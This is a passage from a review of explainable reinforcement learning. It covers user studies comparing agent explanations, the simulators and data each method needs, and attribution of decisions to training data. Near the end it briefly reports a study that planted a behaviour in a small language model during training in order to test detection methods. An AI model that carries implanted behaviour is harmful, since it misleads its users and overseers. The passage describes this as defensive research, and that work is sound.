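2. Correct any action they disagreed with.
3. Receive an updated agent, which the program chose from a set of ready-made policies because it agreed with most of the corrections so far.
4. Watch the old and new versions side by side.
5. Accept or reject the update.

An update chosen in this way can easily do harm. Suppose a participant corrects four moves on a board without lava, and one of the available policies matches all four corrections. The program will select that policy even if it leads the agent into lava on other boards.

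The researchers analysed results from 280 people in four groups, which differed in what they saw after each update:

| Group | Participants | What they saw |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 69 | A notice that the agent had changed, with no choice to reject it |
| Same scene | 62 | Both versions on the board where they had given corrections |
| Random scene | 76 | Both versions on a randomly chosen board |
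| Contrast | 73 | Both versions on the board where their scores differed most |

In the control group, 74% of updates improved the agent's score on the corrected board, but only 65% improved its average score over 18 boards. So a person who accepted every update would usually be right, but would also accept the 35% that did not improve the average.

Solomon and colleagues gave each choice a local score, based on whether the chosen version was better on the corrected board, and an overall score, based on whether it was better across the 18 boards.

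The same-scene group had the best local score. It did significantly better than the contrast group (p = 0.04) and the random-scene group (p < 0.0001), but its advantage over the control group was not significant (p = 0.088). The contrast group had the best overall score and did significantly better than the same-scene group (p = 0.003) and the other two groups (p < 0.0001).

The difference was greatest when we separate helpful updates from harmful ones:

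| Choice scored on | Effect of update | Same scene | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corrected board | Helped | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| The corrected board | Did harm | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| All 18 boards | Helped | Slightly lower | Slightly higher |
| All 18 boards | Did harm | 42.0% | 72.7% |

People in the same-scene group recognised harmful updates only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. Their replay was accurate, but it came from the board where the update was most likely to look good, because the program had chosen the new policy to match their corrections there. Participants who saw the agent follow those corrections had good reason to believe it had improved on that board, but it was a mistake to assume it had improved everywhere.

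This is direct evidence that the best explanation depends on the question. Other studies that support this conclusion often differ in their agents, tasks and participants, any of which could explain why one method did better. Here, the same-scene and contrast groups did the same task with the same set of policies, and both watched two versions side by side. The replays differed only in which board they showed. The replay that worked better for one question worked worse when the researchers scored the same choices against a different question.

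Participants, however, made a single choice to accept or reject the update, and nobody told them to judge it only for the corrected board. People who knew they would be judged on all 18 boards might have been more careful about what they concluded from one replay.

The contrast group also ended up with better agents, which scored 9.77 on average, compared with 9.02 in the random-scene group and 8.11 in the control group. At the end, participants could play themselves or let the agent play for them, with a bonus that depended on the score. In the contrast group, participants who let the agent play had significantly better agents than those who played themselves (p = 0.006). No other group showed this difference, which suggests that participants in the contrast group had a better idea of when to rely on their agent.

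Average satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. It was 4.98 in the same-scene group, 4.90 in the contrast group and 4.61 in the random-scene group. When asked whether the replays helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent, the same-scene group gave significantly higher ratings than the contrast group (5.06 against 4.55), which is reasonable because they saw their own corrections take effect. A company that chose its explanations by customer ratings might therefore pick same-scene replays, even though they hide harmful updates.

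### From the grid to a real update

The study used a small grid with four actions, and its participants were not experts. Each update replaced one policy with another from a set of six that the researchers had trained in advance with different rewards. A manufacturer's update may change a car's behaviour in only a few situations, and such differences would be harder to find and harder for a passenger to notice.

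A more serious problem with the contrast replays is that the program had to know the true value of every ball and hazard to find the board where the two versions' scores differed most. A manufacturer that had a score matching what the passenger wanted could simply tell the passenger that the new version was worse. But perhaps nobody knows exactly how much this passenger values speed compared with smooth driving.

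The board with the greatest contrast can give the wrong impression of whether an update helped. Suppose an update raises the score by 6 on one board and lowers it by 3 on each of three others. The update lowers the score by 0.75 on average, but the program would show the board where it gains 6. Showing a second board would help here, as would stating how often the new version does worse.

DISAGREEMENTS could select scenes without a known score by treating the old and new versions as the two agents. But if the update changed the rewards, the two versions' Q-values would measure different things, and opposite valuations could again cancel out. Solomon and colleagues did not test whether clips selected this way would help people as much.

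Clips of either kind also don't show how often a change occurs. To capture such patterns, Rachum and colleagues propose a behaviour measure, which is any function m(π) that assigns a number to a policy π. For the highway car, m could be the average number of lane changes per minute. If m were 2 for the old version and 5 for the new one, a passenger would learn that the new version changes lanes 2.5 times as often, which five clips of lane changes could not show.

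People can only measure a behaviour they have thought of. If the manufacturer measured only crashes and lane changes, it would miss a new habit of braking too often. Clips of situations where the two agents act differently could reveal that habit, and the manufacturer could then measure how common it is.

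## What happens when explanation methods are combined

Clips that reveal an agent's new habit and a count of how often it occurs are more useful together than apart. It is harder to tell whether other explanation methods complement each other in the same way. If people do well with two explanations, only one of them may have helped, so an experiment also needs groups that see each explanation alone.

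### What each method can add

Suppose a passenger wants to know whether the car gives more weight to speed or to driving in the right-hand lane. HIGHLIGHTS could select a moment in heavy traffic when the choice of action matters. Reward bars for that moment could show the reason for the car's choice, such as 5 points of expected reward from the right-hand lane and only 2 from speed. A COViz video could then show the car settling in the right-hand lane, while the alternative path leads further up the road.

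Each method provides information that the others don't. On an empty road, the bars for different actions might look almost the same, so the passenger can learn from them only if the state is well chosen. The passenger also needs the bars to tell whether the car moved right to be in that lane or because it receives points for any lane change, and needs the video to see how those points affect the car's driving.

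Even in a test of a purely local explanation, someone has to choose which states to explain. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, point out that researchers usually make this choice without treating it as part of the explanation. If a study seems to show that reward bars work, the result may be partly due to the researchers picking informative states.

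### Motive and consequence together

The strongest evidence for combining methods comes from two user studies of COViz that Amitai and colleagues reported in 2023. Participants looked at four states for each of three highway agents with different rewards, then answered questions about pairs of rewards, such as whether the green car gave more weight to high speed or changing lanes.

In the first study, each person saw only one kind of explanation. The researchers recruited 147 people online and analysed the answers of 115, after excluding those who failed an attention check or finished unusually quickly. In the second study, each of 49 people saw a different kind of explanation for each agent.

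| What people saw | Participants in first study | Correct in first study | Correct in second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | 27 | 31% | Not included |
| COViz | 30 | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 31 | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 27 | 64% | 63% |

In both studies, the combination was significantly better than either explanation alone (p < 0.001), while COViz and the bars did not differ significantly. Amitai and colleagues describe the single-explanation results as better than random, which implies that chance was 40% or less. If people could also answer that the agent had no preference, as in an earlier study with the same kind of task, chance would be about 33%.

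The combination helped most with the agent that receives 8 points for being in the right-most lane and 3 for changing lanes. That agent has to change lanes to reach the right-most lane, so viewers can easily confuse the two preferences.

Some of the improvement may have come from the extra reward bars. The combination showed bars for both the agent's chosen action and the alternative, while people who saw only reward bars saw them just for the chosen action. Seeing bars for only one action can suggest the wrong reason for it, as in the earlier example of the car that moved right. A group that saw both sets of bars without the video would have shown how much the video added.

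Another weakness of the second study is that participants always saw the combination last, after practising with the other two explanations. The first study did not have this problem and produced almost the same scores.

People who saw both explanations did better than guessing on the randomly drawn states that revealed little, unlike those who saw only one. On more informative random states, performance did not differ significantly between the kinds of explanation. A second explanation may therefore be most useful when the state reveals little.

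### Choosing the states well

Huber and colleagues tested two ways of choosing states, each with and without saliency maps. They recruited 133 people online and split them into four groups. Everyone watched summaries of three Pac-Man agents: one trained with the game's normal rewards, one that earned points only for power pills, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. Each summary had five clips, chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV or at random from the agent's recordings. Two of the groups saw the clips with saliency maps overlaid in green.

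In one task, people chose which of two agents should play for them, so guessing would be right half the time. In another, they selected up to three objects that they thought mattered most to each agent, earning points for good choices and losing points for bad ones. For the power-pill agent, two of the six objects earned a point and the other four lost one, so random choices would average below zero.

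| Clips | Saliency maps | Chose the better agent | Score for picking objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 54% | 1.5 |
| Random | Yes | 65% | 0.73 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 70% | 2.5 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 71% | 2.55 |

Better clips had a large effect. They significantly improved object scores both with maps (p = 0.00003) and without (p = 0.008), and people without maps also made better choices of agent (p = 0.014).

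The maps did not significantly improve either score. They may have done harm with random clips, where the object score fell by half. The researchers tested only for the improvement they had predicted, so their analysis could not identify this fall as significant.

The participants' written descriptions of the agents suggest that people still learned different things from the two methods. The HIGHLIGHTS clips helped them recognise what an agent was pursuing, such as blue ghosts. The maps helped them notice that the agents paid attention mainly to the area around Pac-Man. Among people who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips, those who also saw maps scored higher for their descriptions (2.13 against 1.50), but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.088).

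In 2022, Septon and colleagues used the same design with reward bars in place of saliency maps. They analysed answers from 127 people who saw highway agents and 159 who saw Pac-Man agents. For each pair of rewards, participants said which one the agent prioritised, or that it had no preference. With three possible answers, random guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

The bars significantly improved people's answers in both environments. HIGHLIGHTS made a significant difference only in Pac-Man, and only among people who didn't see the bars (p = 0.002). Overall, people who saw bars for HIGHLIGHTS states did no better than people who saw bars for random states.

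The bars had an advantage in this task because the questions were about the same types of reward that the bars displayed. But the bars also had a disadvantage, because people who had them saw a still image of each state, while people without them watched a video.

Septon and colleagues found signs that HIGHLIGHTS had some added benefit when an agent's preferences were close together. One question was about the fast highway car, which receives 8 points for speed and 5 for changing lanes. Another was about a Pac-Man agent that valued blue ghosts only slightly more than normal pills.

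| What people saw | Correct about the fast car | Correct about the Pac-Man agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS clips | 26% | 30% |
| Random states with bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS states with bars | 55% | 31% |

This is weak evidence for the combination. For the fast car, the gain from 44% to 55% is well within the margin of error. For the Pac-Man agent, HIGHLIGHTS only raised people's accuracy to about the level of guessing, and adding bars made almost no difference. People without HIGHLIGHTS did worse than guessing, so they were probably drawn to the wrong answer.

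### Mental load

Two explanations take more effort to read than one. Researchers at Oregon State University measured this effort in an experiment with 124 people in autumn 2018. They published the first results in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* and a longer analysis in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020).

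The agent controlled a tank surrounded by four areas and had to attack an object in one of them. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its friends. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's target and then saw what it did. A random guess had a 25% chance of being correct. One group received no explanation, one saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, and one saw both.

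At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers gave equal weight to four ideas: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets.

People who saw both the bars and the maps wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005), but this does not show that the two together were better than the bars alone. Seeing the bars also made a significant difference when everyone who saw them was compared with everyone who did not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

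The descriptions also reveal what people learned from each explanation:

| What people noticed | Number who noticed it | How many of them had seen the relevant explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to maximise its score | 46 | 36 had seen bars |
| The agent expects penalties it will not receive | 8 | 8 had seen bars |
| The agent acts differently when it is about to die | 15 | 10 had seen maps |

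The second row refers to a flaw in the agent. During training it sometimes acted at random and hit its friends, so it learned to expect penalties for hitting them. It still expected these penalties after training, when the random actions had stopped. People could see the mistake in the bars, which showed expected penalties even for attacks on enemies.

The evidence that the maps made a difference is weaker. About half of all participants had seen maps, so even if the maps had no effect, there would be about a 15% chance that at least 10 of the 15 people in the last row had seen them.

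No group was best at predicting the agent's next target at every decision. At three of the 14 decisions, participants who had seen both explanations did worst and those who had seen none did best. At one of these three, the agent attacked the weakest enemy. One participant without explanations predicted this because that enemy was the weakest. Another, who had seen both explanations, considered the agent's own health, its friends, its enemies and the enemies' health, and chose the wrong target.

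At another decision, everyone who had seen only bars was wrong. Anderson and colleagues suggest that they needed the maps to see how much the agent considered its own health. The group with both explanations did best there, but no better than guessing.

The researchers also asked how rushed people felt. If the demands of the two explanations simply added up, we would expect

pressure with both = pressure with maps + pressure with bars − pressure with neither

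The last term removes the demands of the game itself, which would otherwise count twice. For example, if the ratings were 8 for maps, 10 for bars and 6 for neither, the expected rating for both would be 12. Participants with both explanations felt significantly more rushed than this formula predicted (p = 0.015). They also ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

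However, people who saw the combined display had much more to read than the two single explanations put together. It had 24 reward bars with five saliency maps each, or 120 maps in total, while people who saw only maps received a single row of them. The overload may therefore have come more from this crowded screen than from combining explanations in general.

People can also ignore part of a combined explanation. Participants sometimes predicted the agent's action by imagining what its next explanation would look like. When they had seen both kinds of explanation, 91% of the ones they imagined involved only the reward bars.

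Anderson and colleagues recommend showing explanations on demand, so that people who need more can get them without everyone else being overwhelmed. Huber and colleagues similarly plan to start with a summary and let users request saliency maps. Kim and colleagues' conversational system goes further by selecting an explanation to fit each question.

### Misread explanations

A second explanation can also mislead people who would have done well with the first. In pilot studies for the 2021 Pac-Man experiment, one agent's attention spread over the whole screen because it had not yet learned what was important. Some people thought this agent must be good because it seemed to take more into account. The maps also changed constantly as the video played, and one participant said the green areas were hard to see.

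More recent evidence shows how badly people can misread saliency maps. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, from October 2025, participants used four explanations in turn, never combined. They chose the agent's goal from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time:

| Explanation | Correct |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
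| Description of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. One agent had learned to lose its life as quickly as possible, but people who saw its maps most often thought its goal was to eat dots. The maps may have correctly shown what affected the agent's choice, even though people inferred the wrong goal from them. If someone had already worked out the goal from a video, such a map could change their mind.

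People with experience in artificial intelligence may misread maps less often. In the experiment by Huber and colleagues, 17 of the people who chose between agents had taken a course in the field or done research in it. Those with maps did better than those without, but each group had only four or five of these 17 people.

### Redundant explanations

Adding an explanation that people understand may still have no effect if they can already answer the question. Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, in *xSRL*, presented in May 2025, combined a policy graph with estimates of danger. They started from a graph made by CAPS, the method that adds descriptions in words, and trained two extra networks to estimate the finished agent's future reward and risk. The risk estimate is

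Q_risk(s, a) = E[ c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + … ]

where each c is the cost of breaking a safety rule at that step, such as hitting a wall. The formula is the same as for an ordinary Q-value, with costs in place of rewards. Each group of states in the graph shows the average of both estimates. Some agents have a separate safety policy that takes over when the risk is high, and for these the arrows also show whether an action served the task or safety.

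In the user study, 270 people saw an agent that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker sometimes forced it to take harmful actions. One group of 90 saw reward and risk estimates for the most dangerous states, another saw the CAPS graph, and a third saw both. Participants answered questions about what the agent would probably do in a high-risk state, why it would do this, and whether it would reach the goal safely.

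| Explanation | Correct about unprotected agents | Correct about agents with a safety mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates for single states | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Graph | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Graph with estimates | 60.4% | 77.4% |

These results give little support to Shefin and colleagues' conclusion that the combination was the most effective explanation. For unprotected agents, the estimates added nothing to the graph. For protected agents, they added ten correct answers out of 270, a difference that could easily arise by chance. One score in the paper's breakdown by safety mechanism must be a mistake. It puts the graph alone at only 40.2% for one of the three mechanisms, which would imply a far larger gain, but averaging it with the other two scores, 80% and 73.3%, gives 64.5% instead of 73.7%.

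People also had to choose the safer of two agents, one protected and one not. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Averaged over the three safety mechanisms, 84% chose correctly with the graph, 81% with the combination and 70% with the estimates alone.

The graph shows the agent's whole route, so even without risk estimates people could often see whether it would succeed. The estimates may be more useful to a developer. Shefin and colleagues used them to find the most dangerous groups of states, attack the agent there, and check whether a safety mechanism solved the problem. The user study did not test whether other people could use the estimates this way.

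The estimates also could not correct errors in the graph. The graph predicted the agent's action 63.4% of the time when nobody interfered, but only about a third of the time for agents with a safety mechanism.

### Why satisfaction is a poor measure of understanding

Participants in the COViz studies did best with the combination, but many disliked it. In the second study, 26 of the 49 participants ranked it last. Twenty-eight ranked COViz alone first, although participants gave the fewest correct answers with it. One participant called the combination "too confusing for me". Amitai and colleagues suspect that people disliked the mental effort it required.

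Ratings of satisfaction did not reveal the benefit of the combination either:

| Explanation | Correct in first study | Satisfaction in first study, out of 7 | Satisfaction in second study, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | 31% | 5.4 | Not included |
| COViz | 42% | 4.9 | 5.16 |
| Reward bars | 45% | 5.06 | 5.06 |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 5.29 | 5.04 |

Participants who saw the plain summary gave the highest satisfaction ratings but answered the fewest questions correctly. None of the differences in satisfaction was significant, so we cannot conclude that people prefer worse explanations. But no one could tell from these ratings alone that one group answered twice as many questions correctly as another.

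Other studies have also found that people's opinions of an explanation can be a poor guide to how much it helps them. In the experiments by Septon and colleagues, reward bars gave people a much better idea of the agents' preferences than videos did, but did not make them more satisfied. In the 2025 goal-identification study, people's ratings of how easy and understandable each explanation was did not correlate with their accuracy. When people saw descriptions of the agent's next action, they were right less often the more confident they felt. In the study of policy updates, people gave higher ratings to replays that hid harmful updates.

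Satisfaction and understanding can also rise together. Huber and colleagues found that HIGHLIGHTS clips improved people's analysis of the agents and their satisfaction with the explanations. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, people answered questions about when robots would do a task, or why they had not done it. They answered more questions correctly with a new kind of explanation than with an older method, and rated the new explanations higher even though these were more complex.

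Ratings therefore can't reliably replace a test, because they agree with accuracy in some studies but not in others. This is probably because people can judge how easy an explanation was to follow, but not whether they drew the right conclusion, unless someone tells them the answer. For example, the random Pac-Man clips looked like ordinary, understandable play, but people who watched them performed close to chance.

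Satisfaction still matters because people may stop using an explanation they find tiring, even if it works well in an experiment. Amitai and colleagues suggest revealing the information in stages and letting users control how much they see at once. That might make the combination less tiring, but they have not tested whether people would still answer as accurately.

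## What each method needs: a simulator, stored data or access to the agent

Even the explanation that works best in a user study is no help to someone who can't produce it. A passenger can't see the car's Q-values, a regulator may have only recordings, and a hospital can't return a patient to last Monday to try another drug. This table lists the least that each of the main methods needs:

| Method | Inside of the network | Q-values or action scores | Stored traces | Simulator | Special training | Facts defined by an expert |
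|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map (blurring) | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Saliency map (Grad-CAM) | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Reward decomposition | – | Yes, for each reward type | – | – | Of the agent | Reward types |
| COViz | – | Yes | – | Resettable | – | – |
| HIGHLIGHTS | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| ASQ-IT | – | – | Yes | – | – | Predicates |
| SySLLM | – | – | Yes, with rewards | – | – | Rules for turning states into text |
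| VIPER decision tree | – | Yes | – | Ordinary | Of the tree | – |
| Policy graph | – | Estimates of each state's value | Yes | – | – | Yes-or-no features |
| DISAGREEMENTS | – | Yes, from both agents | – | Resettable | – | – |
| Tracing a decision to training data | – | – | The training data | – | Of extra policies | – |
| Counterfactuals from a learned model | – | – | Yes | – | Of the model | Causal assumptions |

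Most of these methods also need someone to give the agent a state and see which action it chooses. ASQ-IT and SySLLM don't, because the recordings already show what the agent did.

The usual division into model-specific and model-agnostic methods, which Saulières also describes, does not capture some of the differences in what methods need. COViz, for example, works with many types of network but still needs Q-values and a resettable simulator, which few people outside the developer's company will have.

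A method can sometimes replace one requirement with another. The reward decomposition in TalkToAgent doesn't need a specially trained agent, but it does need a simulator and the program that calculates the reward. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real applications may not have a simulator.

### Methods that work from recordings

HIGHLIGHTS scores a state by the gap between its Q-values. The score doesn't depend on what happens afterwards, so a program can calculate it for the states in a recorded drive. If the recording includes the Q-values, the program doesn't need the agent. For 16,000 highway states with five actions each, that means storing 80,000 numbers.

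If the recording includes only states and actions, someone with access to the agent can calculate the Q-values later by feeding it the states. They must use the version of the agent that made the recording, because an updated network would produce the new version's Q-values for clips that show the old version.

ASQ-IT only checks whether certain facts are true in successive frames, so it doesn't use Q-values. Amitai and colleagues used a simulator to build their library of traces, but they treat the policy, the rewards and the behaviour of the traffic as unknown. Once the library exists, a search needs neither the simulator nor the agent. The same search could run on recordings of a real car, or of a human driver, as long as they include the positions of the vehicles.

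### Returning to an earlier state

COViz and DISAGREEMENTS show two possible continuations from the same state, but a recording contains only one. A simulator that can't return to an earlier state is unlikely to produce the other, because a highway car almost never meets exactly the same traffic twice.

The simulator has to save more than what the agent observes. The highway car's 25 numbers describe five vehicles, including itself, but the default road has fifty vehicles besides the car. A scene rebuilt from those numbers would be missing most of the traffic, including vehicles the car might meet a few seconds later. A proper reset restores every vehicle's position, speed and intended lane, the time left in the run, and any memory the agent has of earlier frames.

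The reset must also restore the internal state of the simulator's pseudorandom number generator, the program that produces chance events. Its output looks random but follows entirely from that state. If the reset restores the traffic but not the generator, the second path has different chance events from the first.

Suppose another vehicle has a 20% chance of cutting in during the next few seconds, whatever the car does. If the two paths have separate luck, the chance that the vehicle cuts in on exactly one of them is

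2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%

In almost a third of comparisons, the viewer would see a difference that the car's choice didn't cause. If the reset restores the generator, the vehicle cuts in on both paths or on neither.

This can still fail if pulling out makes one more driver react and that reaction uses up a random number. Every later number would then go to a different event than on the other path. Designers can prevent this by giving each vehicle its own generator.

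Comparing two paths run with the same random numbers shows what would have happened this time if the agent had acted differently. To find out what an action usually leads to, a developer has to run both paths many times with different random numbers and compare the averages.

### What the alternatives cost

COViz simulates an alternative path from every state the agent visits. Amitai and colleagues ran each agent 200 times and followed each alternative for 7 steps. Their agents trained in runs of at most 80 steps. With the same limit on the recorded runs, the number of extra steps for each agent is at most

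200 × 80 × 7 = 112,000

The runs themselves add up to 16,000 more steps, for a total of 128,000. Training the agent took 2,000 runs, or at most 160,000 steps, so preparing the explanations could require 80% as much simulation as training, plus up to 16,000 resets.

This is practical on the simulated highway, where the computer does the work once, before anyone watches a video. It would be much harder with a slow simulator. Covering all four alternative actions instead of one would raise the number of extra steps to 448,000, and also repeating each path 20 times to average out chance would raise it to almost 9 million.

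A developer could reduce the amount of simulation in two ways. One is to save the simulator's state at every step and run an alternative only when someone asks about that moment, which takes 7 steps. The other is to run alternatives from fewer states, as DISAGREEMENTS does by branching only where two agents choose different actions. Amitai and Amir used ten highway runs with each agent in control and followed each disagreement for 10 steps. If every run lasted 80 steps and the agents disagreed a quarter of the time, this would take only 4,000 extra steps.

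### When the simulator differs from the road

If a simulator differs from the real world, an explanation made with it can show correctly what the agent does but be wrong about the consequences. Suppose simulated drivers always brake for a car that pulls out in front of them, but some real drivers don't. A COViz video would correctly show the agent pulling out and then accelerating, but it would also show the manoeuvre ending safely, which might not happen on a real road.

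Recordings from that simulator would also contain no impatient drivers, so HIGHLIGHTS could not select a near-miss with one.

Showing a passenger reward bars doesn't require a simulator, but the bars have the same problem if the agent trained in the same simulator. The agent would have learned that pulling out rarely causes a crash, so the crash bar would be too small. A passenger who saw a small crash bar and a video with a safe ending might think that one confirmed the other, even though both depend on the same mistaken assumption about drivers.

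Developers can check for this by comparing the simulator with recordings from real roads. For example, they could count how often real drivers brake when a car pulls out ahead of them.

### What recordings leave out

Recordings of real driving avoid this problem, but they include only what happened while someone was recording. Suppose a car swerves dangerously in 1% of its runs. The chance that 200 independent runs contain no swerve is

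0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

No search or summary of those recordings could then show one, so a missing clip doesn't prove that the behaviour is absent. Someone who finds no swerve in 200 runs can only say, with 95% confidence, that the car swerves in fewer than about 1.5% of runs. More recordings would help, but slowly:

| How often the event occurs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of recording it |
|---|---|
| 1 run in 100 | 299 |
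| 1 run in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 run in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

These figures are valid only if the runs are independent and resemble the situations where people will use the car. For example, two hundred runs on the same dry afternoon provide little evidence of how the car drives on ice.

Recordings also don't show what an untried action would have led to. If the car always pulls out when it comes up behind a slow lorry, its recordings will contain no example of it staying behind, however many there are. Recordings of other drivers might, but those drivers' choices depended on the circumstances. If they stayed behind the lorry mainly in heavy traffic, staying will look more dangerous than it is, because heavy traffic also causes crashes.

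### Decisions without trial runs

In medicine, researchers often have to work with exactly this kind of record. They can't give a patient a random treatment just to see what happens, and they have no accurate simulator of a patient. Doctors also choose treatments for a reason, so a simple comparison of outcomes can be badly wrong. In this invented example, doctors give a drug mostly to severely ill patients:

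| Patients | Number who received the drug | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 severely ill | 80 | 60% | 50% |
| 100 mildly ill | 20 | 95% | 90% |
| All 200 | 100 | 67% | 82% |

The drug improves survival in both groups but appears harmful overall. Researchers can correct for this if the records include the severity of the illness, but not if a doctor judged the severity by looking at the patient and never wrote it down.

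Off-policy evaluation uses such records to estimate how well a new policy would do if it made the decisions. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, look for the records that have the most effect on this estimate and show them to medical experts. The influence of record j is

influence(j) = estimate from all records − estimate without record j

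One way to make the estimate, called importance sampling, gives extra weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would do. For a single decision, the weight is

w = probability that the new policy chooses the treatment / probability that the doctors chose it

Suppose a hospital has records of 100 patients, one of whom survived after a treatment that doctors gave to similar patients only 2% of the time. If the new policy would always choose that treatment for such patients, this patient has a weight of 1 / 0.02 = 50. If the weighted survivals of all 100 patients add up to 85, the estimated survival rate is 85%. Without this patient, it is (85 − 50) / 99, or about 35%.

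The estimate depends almost entirely on one patient, so it makes sense for a doctor to read that patient's file. The patient might have survived for an unrelated reason, or someone might have entered the wrong treatment. When treatment involves a series of decisions, the weights multiply, so a single record can matter even more.

Gottesman and colleagues worked out how to calculate this influence exactly for importance sampling and for two versions of fitted Q-evaluation, which learns the new policy's Q-values from the records. They also wrote rules for choosing which influential records to show experts. In tests with medical simulations and real intensive-care data, the method revealed limitations in the evaluations.

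Removing one record at a time won't reveal every problem. If a faulty monitor gave false readings for a whole ward, removing any one patient's record might hardly change the estimate. The experts also see only the patients in the records, so they can't tell from the records what would happen to a kind of patient the hospital never treated.

### Tracing a decision to training data

Researchers can ask the same question about an agent's decision: which recordings, if removed, would have changed it? In 2023, Deshmukh and colleagues proposed an answer for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings without trying actions itself. *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (2024), a reproducibility study of their work, tested the method on a grid, three Atari games and a running robot. It works as follows:

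1. Turn each training trajectory, a trace with its rewards, into a list of numbers that represents it.
2. Group similar trajectories into clusters.
3. For each cluster, train a new policy on all the data except that cluster.
4. Give every new policy the state in question and compare its action with the original agent's.
5. Attribute the decision to a cluster whose removal changes the action. If there are several, choose the one whose removal changes the data as a whole the least.

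Suppose an agent driving a car pulls out from behind a lorry. If a new policy trained without the recordings of motorway overtaking stays behind the lorry, the method would attribute the agent's decision to those recordings. A developer who disliked the decision would then know which recordings to examine.

The method needs all the training data and a new policy for every cluster, so only the developer is likely to be able to use it. It also assumes that the missing data caused the change in behaviour, but two policies can differ even after identical training, as the twin cars in the merging task did. To rule out such differences, the developer would have to train several policies for each cluster and several more on the complete data. For ten clusters, training five policies per cluster and five on the complete data would mean training 55 policies.

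Redundant data causes the opposite mistake. If two clusters both contain lorries and overtaking, the agent can learn to overtake from either, so removing only one may change nothing, and the method would then miss the influence of both.

*Know your Trajectory* (2025) notes that clusters can also be hard to interpret, and instead ranks whole trajectories with a measure calculated from the agent's value estimates. This requires no retraining, but it identifies important trajectories rather than the ones from which the agent learned its behavior.

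A long trajectory may also contain several kinds of behaviour. If the decision to pull out traces back to a recording of a 20-minute trip, the developer still doesn't know which part of the trip mattered. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides trajectories into segments that each show one behaviour, such as overtaking, and attributes actions to those segments.

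Tracing a decision back to past experiences is harder in online reinforcement learning, where the agent collects its own data. Removing an early experience changes what the agent does next, and therefore all the experiences that follow. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) extends data attribution to this setting with a local method that measures how the latest experiences affected the agent at a single stage of training. The method doesn't have to work out how training would have gone differently, but it can't show how an early experience led to behaviour that appeared much later.

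Recent evidence suggests caution with such results. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour with a known cause in a small language model during online reinforcement learning, then tested whether attribution methods could find the training examples responsible. Many of these methods use gradients, which show how an example would change the model's adjustable numbers.

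For comparison, Nautiyal ranked the training steps by gradient size alone, which did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance. In two of three training runs, this ranking matched or beat the best method designed to detect the planted behaviour. A method can therefore appear to identify the cause of a behaviour when it has only identified the steps with large updates.

When Nautiyal controlled for the fluency of the text, the results for individual examples varied between training runs. One signal held in all three runs, so attribution may still be useful, but developers shouldn't rely on a single run.

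### Estimating what would have happened

Attribution explains where a decision came from. If there is no simulator to show what another action would have led to, researchers can replace it with a model trained on the recordings to predict the next state from the current state and action.

This works only if the recordings include enough examples of the other action in similar states. Errors also build up, because each prediction becomes the starting point for the next. If every prediction has an independent 95% chance of being right, a 7-step path has only about a 70% chance of being entirely right.

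A patient's doctor may want to know what would have happened to this patient, rather than to patients in general. Answering that requires holding fixed the chance factors that affected the patient. A simulator can do this by restoring its random number generator, but a patient's chance factors aren't recorded. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, infer them from what happened. Their method looks for a sequence of actions that differs from the real one in at most k places and would have led to a better outcome.

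They assume that chance works according to a Gumbel-Max model:

next state = the s′ with the largest value of log T(s′ | s, a) + g(s′)

T is the transition function, and each g(s′) is a random number that represents chance. The method finds which values of g fit the observed outcome, then keeps those values and changes the action.

With only two outcomes, this is equivalent to giving the patient a single luck number between 0 and 1. Suppose treatment A helps 50% of patients and treatment B helps 70%. Under the model, A works if the number is below 0.5, and B works if it is below 0.7. If a patient received A and did not improve, their number must be at least 0.5. B would have worked if the number was between 0.5 and 0.7, which has a 0.2 / 0.5 = 40% chance.

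That is much lower than the 70% for patients in general, because A's failure is evidence that this patient is hard to treat. But the 40% depends on the assumption that the same luck affects both treatments in this way. The answer would be 70% if the luck for A and B were unrelated, and 100% if B worked for everyone whom A failed. All three possibilities are consistent with the same success rates, so no amount of data on how often each treatment works can show which is right.

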